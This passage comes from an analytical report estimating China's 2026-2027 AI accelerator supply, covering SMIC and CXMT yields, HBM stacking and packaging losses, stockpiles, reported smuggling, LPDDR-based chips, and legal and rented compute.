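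Subsidies work in the same direction. Goldberg and colleagues point out that subsidies have a multiplier effect where learning is strong, because the extra output also cuts future costs. But they don't find China's support unusually large for the size of its market, so it may only match what competitors receive. A captive market could also weaken the pressure to improve. If Hatch and Mowery are right that learning takes deliberate effort, a foundry that can sell everything it makes may put its best engineers on adding capacity rather than improving yields.

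The Financial Times figures allow a rough estimate of how fast SMIC improved. If defect density on N+2 fell from 0.24 to 0.14 in a year and the floor is TSMC's 0.09, *τ* is about ten months. Another year at that pace would have brought yield on the 910C's dies to about 50% in early 2026. With a floor of 0.12, yield would have been 44%, and with no floor, 59%, just short of Huawei's 60% target. Two press reports aren't enough to determine both the floor and the speed, so these figures only illustrate the range.

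Yield on N+3 is harder to estimate because nobody has published a figure for an accelerator die made on it. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of a phone processor found progress in density but a large remaining gap in efficiency. Because of this gap, more accelerators may fail their power limits. The next table assumes that N+3 began 2026 at 0.4 defects per square centimetre, equivalent to a 20% yield on the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die, and applies three pairs of values for *D∞* and *τ*.

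| Ramp | *D∞* | *τ* | Yield, end of 2026 | Yield, end of 2027 | Good pairs per wafer, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, TSMC's floor | 0.09 | 6 months | 59% | 68% | 49 |
| Middle, slightly slower than N+2 | 0.12 | 12 months | 41% | 53% | 38 |
| Slow, worse tools and long cycles | 0.20 | 18 months | 30% | 36% | 26 |

The middle case is the most reasonable guess because the fast case requires SMIC to improve at roughly TSMC's pace with worse equipment, and the slow case requires N+3's ramp to go worse than reports suggest N+2's did. The yield range for the end of 2026 is 30–59%, compared with 38–58% under the same formula if N+3 had N+2's 2025 defect density.

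All of these figures describe a single line that has been running since the start of 2026. New factories have to go through part of the ramp themselves, so the faster China expands, the larger the share of its wafers that will come from lines with poor yields. Nenni reports that TSMC claims yields at its overseas factories comparable to those in Taiwan, but TSMC can install the same machines everywhere, while Huawei's affiliated plants may use a different mix of equipment from SMIC's. In the middle case, if a third of China's N+3 wafers at the end of 2027 came from lines running a year behind, average yield would be about 49% instead of 53%.

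## What is lost in stacking memory and assembling packages

The yields discussed so far are for logic dies. When HBM supply limits production, the more important losses happen while making memory stacks and joining them to the logic. A stack contains eight or more memory dies, and one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. A failure in final assembly can then ruin several finished stacks at once.

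### From memory wafer to finished stack

HBM starts as DRAM printed on a wafer, like ordinary computer memory, but its dies take up more silicon because they need room for vertical connections. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that one ordinary memory chip from SK Hynix, the Korean company that leads the HBM market, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.16 for the company's HBM3. An HBM die therefore has about 1.85 times the area of an ordinary die with the same capacity, so more defects fall on it.

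The vertical connections are through-silicon vias, narrow holes etched into the silicon and filled with metal. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) gives their size as 3 to 5 micrometres across and less than 100 micrometres deep. The factory then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the back of the wafer until the vias show, and adds solder bumps to both faces. The top die of each stack needs no vias and has bumps on one side only.

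More layers require thinner dies, which warp and break more easily. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Fuels HBM4 Race* (2026) cites analysts who think 16-layer stacks need wafers about 30 micrometres thick, compared with roughly 50 for 12 layers. But SK Hynix said at a conference in August that its 16-layer dies are around 50 micrometres thick, according to James (2026) in *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. CXMT has less of this problem. Its newest memory, HBM3E, has eight layers with 3,000 vias each, according to the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu in *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). SK Hynix had to make its dies about 40% thinner when it went from eight layers to 12 in HBM3.

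The memory dies sit on a base die, which routes signals between the stack and the accelerator. Zakaria explains that memory makers could make base dies with their own DRAM processes until about HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, when base dies began to need advanced logic. CXMT can presumably make its own base dies for HBM3E, but later generations will be a problem because it would have to get the dies from a foundry such as SMIC.

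The factory then stacks the dies on the base, joins the bumps, fills the gaps between layers and tests the result. Patel and colleagues think yield is a bigger problem on the wafer than in stacking, which gets most of the attention. The vias have to carry power up the stack, and DRAM draws a lot of power each time it refreshes. The finished stack also has to reach its promised speed without using too much power or overheating.

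### How losses compound

Suppose each layer (one memory die and its join to the layer below) succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A stack of *n* layers then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per layer, about 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks work. (Patel and colleagues give 87% for 12 layers, which is slightly too low.) Real stacks may do worse because small flaws add up, so a slight unevenness that is harmless across a few layers can make a 12-layer stack fail.

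The table works backwards from a stack's yield to the success rate that each layer needs.

| Stack yield | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| 40% | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| 70% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| 80% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

A company with a 25% yield on eight-layer stacks loses about 16% of layers. Halving that loss to 8% would double the stack yield to just over 50%. A yield of 25% can therefore improve quickly, much as the yield of a large logic die does when defect density falls. But a company that adds layers before it has fixed its process will lose much of the gain. With 8% of layers lost, the stack yield falls from 51% with eight layers to 37% with 12.

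This calculation treats a faulty die and a faulty join as the same thing. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) separates them into stack loss, from defective dies, and assembly loss, from defects in joining them. *Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018) gives a formula that does the same. With the vias and bonds combined into one term, it is roughly

*Stack yield = (product of all die yields) × (product of all joining yields)*

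It applies when nobody tests the dies before stacking them. A manufacturer that tests first can remove most of the first product.

### What testing and repair change

TechPowerUp reports that the yield of CXMT's DDR5, its ordinary computer memory, has reached about 80%, up from 50% when production began. Suppose CXMT had 1,000 HBM dies with that yield. If it stacked them without testing, only 17% of the 125 eight-die stacks, or 21, would contain eight good dies. With perfect testing, it could make 100 stacks from the 800 good dies. If each join succeeded 99% of the time, CXMT would finish with 19 good stacks without testing and 92 with it.

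Some stacking methods don't allow bad dies to be removed before bonding. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the factory joins whole wafers and cuts them up afterwards, so each bad die is bonded to whatever lies above and below it. James (2026), in *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026*, explains that HBM instead needs die-to-wafer bonding, which places pre-tested dies one at a time. This is slower than bonding whole wafers. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) says that using known-good dies is too expensive for high-volume products and recommends building in spare parts for repair instead. HBM sells at a high enough price to justify the expense, especially in China, where it is scarce.

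Tests also miss some faults. If about 3% of the dies that pass are bad, as in the earlier example based on Liu and colleagues' model, about a quarter of eight-die stacks will contain at least one bad die. Wafer tests also can't catch damage done later, when the factory thins and bonds the die.

Spare vias can replace faulty ones. Without spares, a layer with 3,000 vias has a 99% chance of working only if no more than about three vias in a million fail. If one in 10,000 failed, 74% of layers would work, but only 9% of eight-layer stacks would. Adding one shared spare to each group of ten vias would raise the stack yield to over 99%, as long as the failures were independent.

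A connection and its spare often don't fail independently. *YAP+* (Chen and Gupta, 2025) models joints between two surfaces covered in copper pads, where a dust particle one micrometre thick can leave a gap hundreds of micrometres wide. Such a gap can disable both a connection and its spare. Misalignment is worse, because it usually extends farther than the distance between a pad and its spare. Spares deal well with scattered faults, but a manufacturer has to fix alignment in the bonding machine.

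### Film, reflow and hybrid bonding

Of the three large HBM makers, Samsung and Micron use thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). They put a sheet of film on each die and press the die onto the stack with heat, one layer at a time. SK Hynix uses mass reflow moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It places all the dies first, melts the solder joints in a single heating step and fills the gaps with a moulding compound.

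Reflow is faster than film because it joins every layer at once. It also puts less stress on the bumps, and its filler carries heat away better. Film controls warping better because the pressure holds each die flat. SK Hynix dealt with warping in reflow by adding a temporary bonding step, which Zakaria thinks CXMT may copy.

CXMT is reportedly adopting reflow for HBM3 and later generations. When Zakaria wrote in late 2025, export controls did not cover the bonding machines for HBM, so the difficulty lay mostly in know-how and materials. SK Hynix spent years developing its moulding compound with the Japanese company NAMICS and has an exclusive deal for it. Some Chinese sources name a domestic firm, Huahai Chengke, as CXMT's supplier, but this is unconfirmed. Zakaria expects CXMT and any domestic supplier to need years of joint work to reach high yields.

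The published yields don't show that either method is clearly better. TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) relays Korean press reports on both companies' HBM4. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets*, SK Hynix puts its HBM3E yield close to 80% in May 2024, two months after mass production began. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) includes a lower estimate from unnamed sources.

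| Method | Product | When | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Samsung HBM4 | February 2026 | Below 60% |
| Film | Samsung HBM4 | August 2026 | 80% |
| Reflow | SK Hynix HBM3E | May 2024 | Close to 80% |
| Reflow | SK Hynix HBM3E | October 2026 | About 70% |
| Reflow | SK Hynix HBM4 | August 2026 | In the 80% range |
| Hybrid | Samsung HBM4 prototypes | January 2026 | About 10% |

In 2025, Patel and colleagues still considered Samsung's yields worse than its rivals'. By August 2026, Samsung had apparently caught up while still using film. One Korean outlet credits improvements in the film process, while another credits the underlying DRAM, whose yield had passed 80% early that year.

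The DRAM figure makes the 80% for HBM4 harder to interpret. If the DRAM yield was still about 80%, the HBM4 figure can't include dies lost on the wafer, because any stacking losses would then push it below 80%. If the DRAM yield had risen to 90%, the HBM4 figure could include them, but only if about 99% of layers in a 12-layer stack were attached correctly. Samsung uses a different measure for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race*, reports a "reliability" yield from internal tests, which suggests the share of samples that passed stress tests rather than a share of production.

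Hybrid bonding joins dies without solder. The manufacturer polishes two dies flat, then uses heat and pressure to bond their copper pads and the insulation around them directly. This saves height, which matters because a stack can't be taller than the logic die beside it. But the surfaces have to be extremely clean. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips made of several dies, uses Seeds' formula for the chance that no particle spoils the bond. With 0.05 harmful particles per square centimetre and dies of 1.5 cm², 93% of bonds would be clean. That would limit the yield to 56% for eight layers and 31% for 16, before counting other faults.

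Samsung's 10% yield may therefore reflect a process in which most layers succeed, about 87% of them if its prototypes had 16 layers. Memory makers have also found ways to delay hybrid bonding. The industry's standards body raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4, which leaves room for solder bumps, and SK Hynix now doesn't expect to use hybrid bonding before HBM5. CXMT can do without it for years if it stays with eight or 12 layers.

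### What people have reported about CXMT

CXMT has moved through the HBM generations quickly. Patel and colleagues expected its eight-layer HBM2 to enter mass production in the first half of 2025. Late that year, Zakaria still described CXMT as more than two generations behind the leaders, and cited experts who doubted that its HBM3 yield would pass 40% before the second half of 2026. He attributed this partly to the switch to reflow.

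By September 2026, CXMT had skipped ahead to what was being called HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* relays a report by The Information that trial production had started and that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the chips. A standard eight-die HBM3E stack holds 24 GB, the stack size that Huawei's 950DT needs.

On 28 October, Reuters put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source told Reuters that CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. This fits Zakaria's view that CXMT's DRAM process, three generations behind the leaders, was good enough for HBM up to HBM3. The experts' forecast may therefore have been about right for memory of this speed, even though the product is called HBM3E.

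The Reuters report relies on two anonymous people and defines yield loosely, as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications. This leaves unclear whether the chips are single dies or finished stacks. CXMT did not comment. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026), an article in a Korean business newspaper, relays estimates that two investment banks published in early December.

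| Source | When (2026) | HBM3E yield | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, two people | 28 October | 20–30% | Chips that meet specifications |
| HardverFokusz.hu | 29 October | About 20% | Apparently 30% on the wafer × 70% in stacking |
| Nomura | 3 December | About 25% | After final test |
| Morgan Stanley | 5 December | About 40% | Not stated |

HardverFokusz.hu is a weak source, and its explanation of how the two stages combine is garbled, but its yields for them multiply to 21%. By those figures, most of CXMT's losses occur on the wafer, because a 70% stacking yield over eight layers means that 96% of layers succeed. If all the losses came from stacking, a 21% yield would mean that only 82% of layers succeeded and that CXMT was bad at bonding.

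A 30% yield on the wafer is possible, though it seems low for a company that reaches 80% on DDR5. If defects are random, the larger area of an HBM die would lower the yield from 80% to about 66%. It would fall to 30% if only about 45% of the remaining dies had working vias and met the stricter speed and power requirements. Asia Business Daily reported in 2024 that via yields for HBM3E were around 40% to 60% across the industry. CXMT may have the same problem that the Korean companies had two years earlier.

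Morgan Stanley's estimate of 40% and Nomura's of 25% came out two days apart, so rapid improvement can't explain the difference. Both would be right if Morgan Stanley counted stacks before the final test, Nomura counted them after it, and about 63% passed. Or one bank may have better sources. Morgan Stanley believes mass production began in November, which fits Reuters' report that CXMT planned limited production within two months.

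How yield is defined makes a large difference to an estimate of supply. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a 24-gigabit die would cover 150 mm². About 417 would fit on a wafer, enough for 52 eight-die stacks if everything worked. A 40% yield for the whole process would give 21 stacks per wafer. If the 40% covered only stacking, and 30% of dies survived the wafer stage, the result would be six. Nomura's 25% gives 13. The safest range for converting wafers into usable stacks at the end of 2026 is 25% to 30%, because Reuters' sources and Nomura roughly agree and Nomura specifies the point at which it measured yield.

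Observers in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach yields of 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to 장. Samsung raised its HBM4 yield from just under 60% to 80% in six months, which meant cutting the failure rate per layer by a little more than half. The same cut would take CXMT from 25% to about 55%, or from 40% to about 67%. For the Chinese forecast to hold, CXMT would therefore have to learn about as fast as Samsung, which has far more experience and better equipment. That would be impressive, but early gains are usually the easiest, and CXMT has already sent customers a revised design meant to improve yield.

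장 also relays a claim from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10–20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024. Yields that low would make CXMT's start look good. The claim is hard to reconcile with SK Hynix's own figure of nearly 80% that May, unless the two figures measure different things. Neither Korean company publishes its HBM3E yields, and companies have an obvious reason to give the press a flattering measure.

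Low yields won't necessarily hold back CXMT's sales. *중CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) reports that low yields are raising CXMT's manufacturing costs, and one of Reuters' sources expects its HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents. But Chinese chip designers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, so CXMT can charge enough to cover a lot of scrap. The scrapped memory still reduces the number of accelerators that can be built, whatever price CXMT charges for the rest.

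Packaging could still cause delays. CXMT is spending 17.1 billion yuan on a plant in Shanghai to package HBM, and 장 reports that its opening has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Huawei's separate supply chain, in which XMC makes the wafers and SJSemi packages them, was still at research scale in August 2025.

### Losses in final assembly

An Ascend 910C combines two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so one unrepairable join failure wastes nine other good parts. The 950DT has six parts, two dies and four stacks, so fewer packages should fail on the same assembly line. The table uses the same probability of a successful join for every part.

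| Success per part | 910C packages that work | Good stacks used per working 910C | 950DT packages that work | Good stacks used per working 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 8.8 | 94% | 4.2 |
| 98% | 82% | 9.8 | 89% | 4.5 |
| 97% | 74% | 10.8 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 60% | 13.4 | 74% | 5.4 |

If losses are spread evenly across parts, the 75% packaging yield that CSIS's sources gave for the 910C implies a success rate of about 97% per part. At that rate, 84% of 950DTs would survive packaging, slightly more than the 80% that Epoch AI assumes. But the losses may not be even. If they all came from joining the two logic dies, the step that Bloomberg's sources found difficult, the 950DT's packaging yield would also be about 75%, because it has two logic dies as well.

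The order of assembly affects how many good parts a failure destroys. Feng and Ma compare two sequences. In chip-first assembly, the factory puts the dies in place and builds the package's wiring around them, so a fault in the wiring ruins the dies. In chip-last assembly, it makes and tests the wiring first, throws away the bad pieces while they are still empty, and then bonds the dies to the good ones. The share of good dies and stacks that end up in a working package is then roughly

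*Chip-first: wiring yield*

*Chip-last: (bonding yield per part)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of parts. With a wiring yield of 85% and a bonding yield of 99%, chip-first assembly would save 85% of the parts in a 910C and chip-last would save 90%. Feng and Ma recommend chip-last for packages with several dies, but the advantage depends on good bonding. In this example, it disappears if bonding succeeds less than 98.4% of the time.

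Feng and Ma also calculate that packaging makes up about half of the manufacturing cost of 900 mm² of 7 nm logic split into several dies on a silicon interposer. That includes the cost of good dies that packaging failures destroy. Adding eight memory stacks makes each failure more expensive. In a country short of HBM, the loss is greater than the price of the stacks, because manufacturers can't simply buy replacements.

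Testing partway through assembly would save some of the memory. Suppose each part of a 910C has a 97% chance of attaching successfully and the factory attaches the logic dies first. Out of 1,000 packages, about 59 would fail before any memory was attached. If the factory could detect these failures at that stage, it would keep 472 stacks for other packages, and its output from a fixed supply of memory would rise by about 6%. For a company limited by logic dies, attaching the memory first would make more sense.

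Designers can also make packages that tolerate faults. Liu and colleagues note that industry standards for linking dies already include spare connections, which take little extra silicon and greatly improve bonding yield. They also model whole spare dies, but a spare HBM stack would be a poor use of scarce memory. A cheaper option is to sell packages with one failed stack as a lower-tier product. If each stack in an eight-stack package has a 97% chance of bonding successfully, all eight work in 78% of packages and at least seven work in 98%. This would suit Huawei only if the failed stack didn't disturb the others and customers accepted an eighth less memory.

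TSMC, which packages most of Nvidia's accelerators, would be the natural benchmark for Chinese assembly, but it doesn't regularly publish its packaging yields. Its customers put large logic dies and expensive HBM into every package and would hardly tolerate losing a quarter of those packages, which suggests that TSMC's yield is considerably higher than the 75% reported for the 910C. An analyst who assumes that Chinese firms will match TSMC still has to guess TSMC's yield.

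Some losses only appear after the chips have shipped. Patel and colleagues report that HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres. Heat is a particular problem for stacked memory, and CXMT is new to the reflow method that has helped SK Hynix manage it. CXMT's HBM3E entered mass production in November at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how long accelerators using it will last.

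## Stockpiles, smuggling and substitute memory

An analyst who knew every yield at SMIC and CXMT would still miss most of Huawei's output. Chinese-made HBM goes into only 16% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. A model of domestic yields can describe the factories correctly and still leave out parts that Huawei bought in earlier years, parts that smugglers bring in, and accelerators that do without HBM. The supply calculation can allow for the first two by adding them to each input:

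*Parts available = good parts made in China + parts taken from stock + parts smuggled in*

Stockpiles can raise output for a year or two before they run out, so a forecast that extrapolates that growth will be too high.

### What Huawei stockpiled

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, usable in both the 910B and the 910C. Huawei bought $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which allows a rough check of that estimate. If all 2.9 million dies work and TSMC's defect density was 0.09, they came from about 66,000 wafers at $7,600 each. If the count includes defective dies, they came from 36,000 wafers at $13,800 each. Both prices are plausible for a 7 nm wafer, so the check supports the estimated number of dies but doesn't show how many work.

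ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Huawei 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs through 2025. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies, and Huawei would have needed 2.4 million if a fifth of its packages failed. Its stockpile of TSMC dies could have supplied all of them. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use up the rest in 2026.

The number of dies Huawei had left at the start of 2026 depends on how many SMIC had added to the stockpile. If SMIC added 600,000 to 650,000 in 2025, as JP Morgan estimated, about 1.1 million dies would have remained, enough for roughly 450,000 910Cs after packaging losses. If it added 2.5 million, as SemiAnalysis forecast, about 3 million would have remained. Huawei was short of wafers for its phones and would have had little reason to stockpile that many accelerator dies without memory for them, so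 SMIC probably made far fewer than SemiAnalysis expected.

The memory stockpile came mostly from Samsung, which had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million in total through direct sales. Other suppliers and routes bring their estimate to 13 million. Epoch AI uses this figure to calculate how many stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026.

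| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stacks bought by Chinese firms | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's assumed share, 80% | 10.4 million |
| Stacks in 300,000 910Bs, four each | 1.2 million |
| Stacks in 610,000 910Cs, eight each | 4.9 million |
| Stacks used, if 20% of packages fail | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left | 2.8 million |
| 910Cs they can complete, after packaging losses | 280,000 |

The result is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so small changes in the assumptions affect it a lot. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, it had enough left for 150,000 910Cs, and if it got 90%, enough for 410,000. If it made only 300,000 910Cs, about the 2025 output that Bloomberg's sources implied, it had enough left for 590,000 more. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last into 2026, but not beyond.

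### Smuggled memory

The December 2024 rule bans exports of bare HBM to China, but its limits on packaged chips depend on processor speed, regardless of the memory attached. Patel and colleagues report that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, used this gap to supply non-functional chips carrying Samsung HBM. The companies' revenue has since returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed it, but they don't rule out other routes.

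Epoch AI uses the same revenue to estimate how much memory got through. Both companies publish monthly sales, and analysts suspect that sudden jumps came from restricted HBM. The calculation is

*Smuggled gigabytes = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per gigabyte*

Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte and that Huawei gets 80% of the memory. Huawei's share for 2025 would be enough for about 150,000 910Cs. Huawei would then have used less of its old stock, which raises the number it can make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. Its share for 2026 would be enough for 80,000 950DTs. With Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80%, these figures correspond to roughly $450 million and $180 million of unexplained revenue. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario. The extra revenue could have an innocent explanation, and the method can't detect smuggling through anyone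 else.

The price is also uncertain. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says that an HBM3E unit cost several hundred dollars a year earlier and now costs about $4,000. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the old price, but the new price works out to $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors' prices had risen as much, the same unexplained revenue would represent only an eleventh of the memory. Brokers and smugglers probably keep much of the increase, so the error should be smaller.

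The Information also reports that packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach the HBM to processors too weak for data-centre use. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages to soften the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp, so smuggled HBM has its own yield, which nobody has measured. TechRadar points out that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or failure rates. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

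According to the same report, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If they do, even a complete record of Huawei's purchases would understate its memory supply.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the source. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory, because CXMT's HBM3E entered mass production in November at the earliest. Either Huawei will make fewer 950DTs in 2026 than Epoch AI assumes, or more of them contain foreign memory.

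### Smuggled accelerators

Smugglers also bring in finished accelerators. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two Monte Carlo simulations, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China. Each simulation draws its uncertain inputs at random many times to see how much the result varies.

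The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s, were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

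Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling has come to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million. The median in the simulation is 530,000 because the simulation allows for false allegations and for missing chips that never reached China.

The second simulation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it uses 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. For example, if 75 sellers sold 1,600 chips each, the year's total would be 120,000. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers arrange to import without going through the market, about 18% of the total in its median case. This method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

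The final figure is a weighted average of random draws from the two simulations, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrows the range when the errors in two estimates are independent. These estimates share some evidence, including press reports that may describe the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000, mainly because it assumes that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and faster generation. The two estimates are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000. Both borrow from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so they aren't fully independent. They are also sensitive to news, and the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

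### An accelerator without HBM

Huawei's 950PR avoids the HBM shortage if Epoch AI is right about its memory. In an image said to be of the chip, large modules sit above and below the logic dies, too far away to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks they are probably LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory used in phones and laptops, or something similar made specially for Huawei. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

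| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | 128 GB | About 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, which can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. To run them at full speed, a 950PR has to perform 625 operations on each byte it reads from memory, while a 950DT needs only 250. How easily a chip can reach that number depends on the workload.

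A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter used. When the model processes a prompt, the chip can read a parameter once and use it for every token in the prompt. If each parameter takes up one byte, a prompt of 1,000 tokens allows 2,000 operations per byte read. That is more than enough to keep either chip's arithmetic units busy, so slow memory has little effect on the speed of this step.

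A chip generates a model's answer one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. With a single user, that allows only two operations per byte read, so the 950PR's arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Its memory bandwidth would limit a model with 100 GB of parameters to about 16 tokens per second, compared with 40 on a 950DT. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each read of the parameters for all of them, but the 950PR would need more than 300 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 125 for the 950DT. Real systems do worse because the chip also has to read separate data for each user's conversation.

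Huawei claims that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 (Uko, 2026, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). This is plausible for processing prompts, since the 950PR has about 3.4 times the H20's arithmetic speed, but it is unlikely to hold for generating answers, because the H20's memory is much faster.

A data centre that uses 950PRs to process prompts still needs other chips to generate the answers. Huawei can't replace all its HBM accelerators with 950PRs without slowing down its customers' models. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents hides this problem because a 950PR and a 950DT count as equal.

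The 950PR also uses up logic wafers. Huawei plans to build 750,000 of them in 2026, and Epoch AI expects 320,000 of the 950DT. Building both takes 3.3 times as many N+3 wafers as building the 950DTs alone. With 24 to 41 good pairs of dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%, the 950PRs need 23,000 to 39,000 wafers, or 1,900 to 3,300 a month. If only 20% of the dies work, the 950PRs need about 5,500 wafers a month, more than a quarter of China's advanced output, which Nikkei Asia puts at under 20,000 a month. If Huawei had kept to HBM, it could have left those wafers for its phones or for Cambricon.

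Huawei appears to be continuing the PR line. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* that the 960PR will have twice the expected performance at 4-bit precision. If it also uses slow memory, its logic will be even harder to use fully when the chip generates answers.

### Legal imports and rented compute

Legal purchases were once a major source of compute. Almost half of the 460,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count came from about 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. The US government eased that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then discouraged purchases.

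The United States began considering licences for the faster H200 in January 2026. According to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026), deliveries were still negligible in July. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that shipments had stopped and that the company had no current plans for more (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026), but she didn't explain why.

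Those sales were only 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, but they were large by Chinese standards. At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 to 95,000 H200s, each equal to one H100 in arithmetic speed. By comparison, Epoch AI expects a full year of Chinese HBM to supply 240,000 950DTs, which equal about 120,000 H100s. One policy decision can therefore change China's supply as much as a large improvement in CXMT's yields.

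ChinaTalk estimated the number of chips rented abroad by adding up known and suspected projects, then allowing for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) reports that contracted data-centre capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Not all of that capacity is built, used for AI or rented to Chinese companies.

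Chinese developers seem able to use these chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating over long distances, but the chips in a training run mainly need fast links to one another, not to China. Data-centre professionals told Caijing that many Chinese companies train models abroad and run them at home. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in the United States, and a White House official has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's restrictions on sending data abroad make it harder to use foreign data centres to serve Chinese users.

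This source is now at risk. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in early November, Chinese companies were trying to secure more Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington acted. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that the US licensing rule that followed applies above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Data centres that already have customers covered by the rule get 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

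### How much each source contributes

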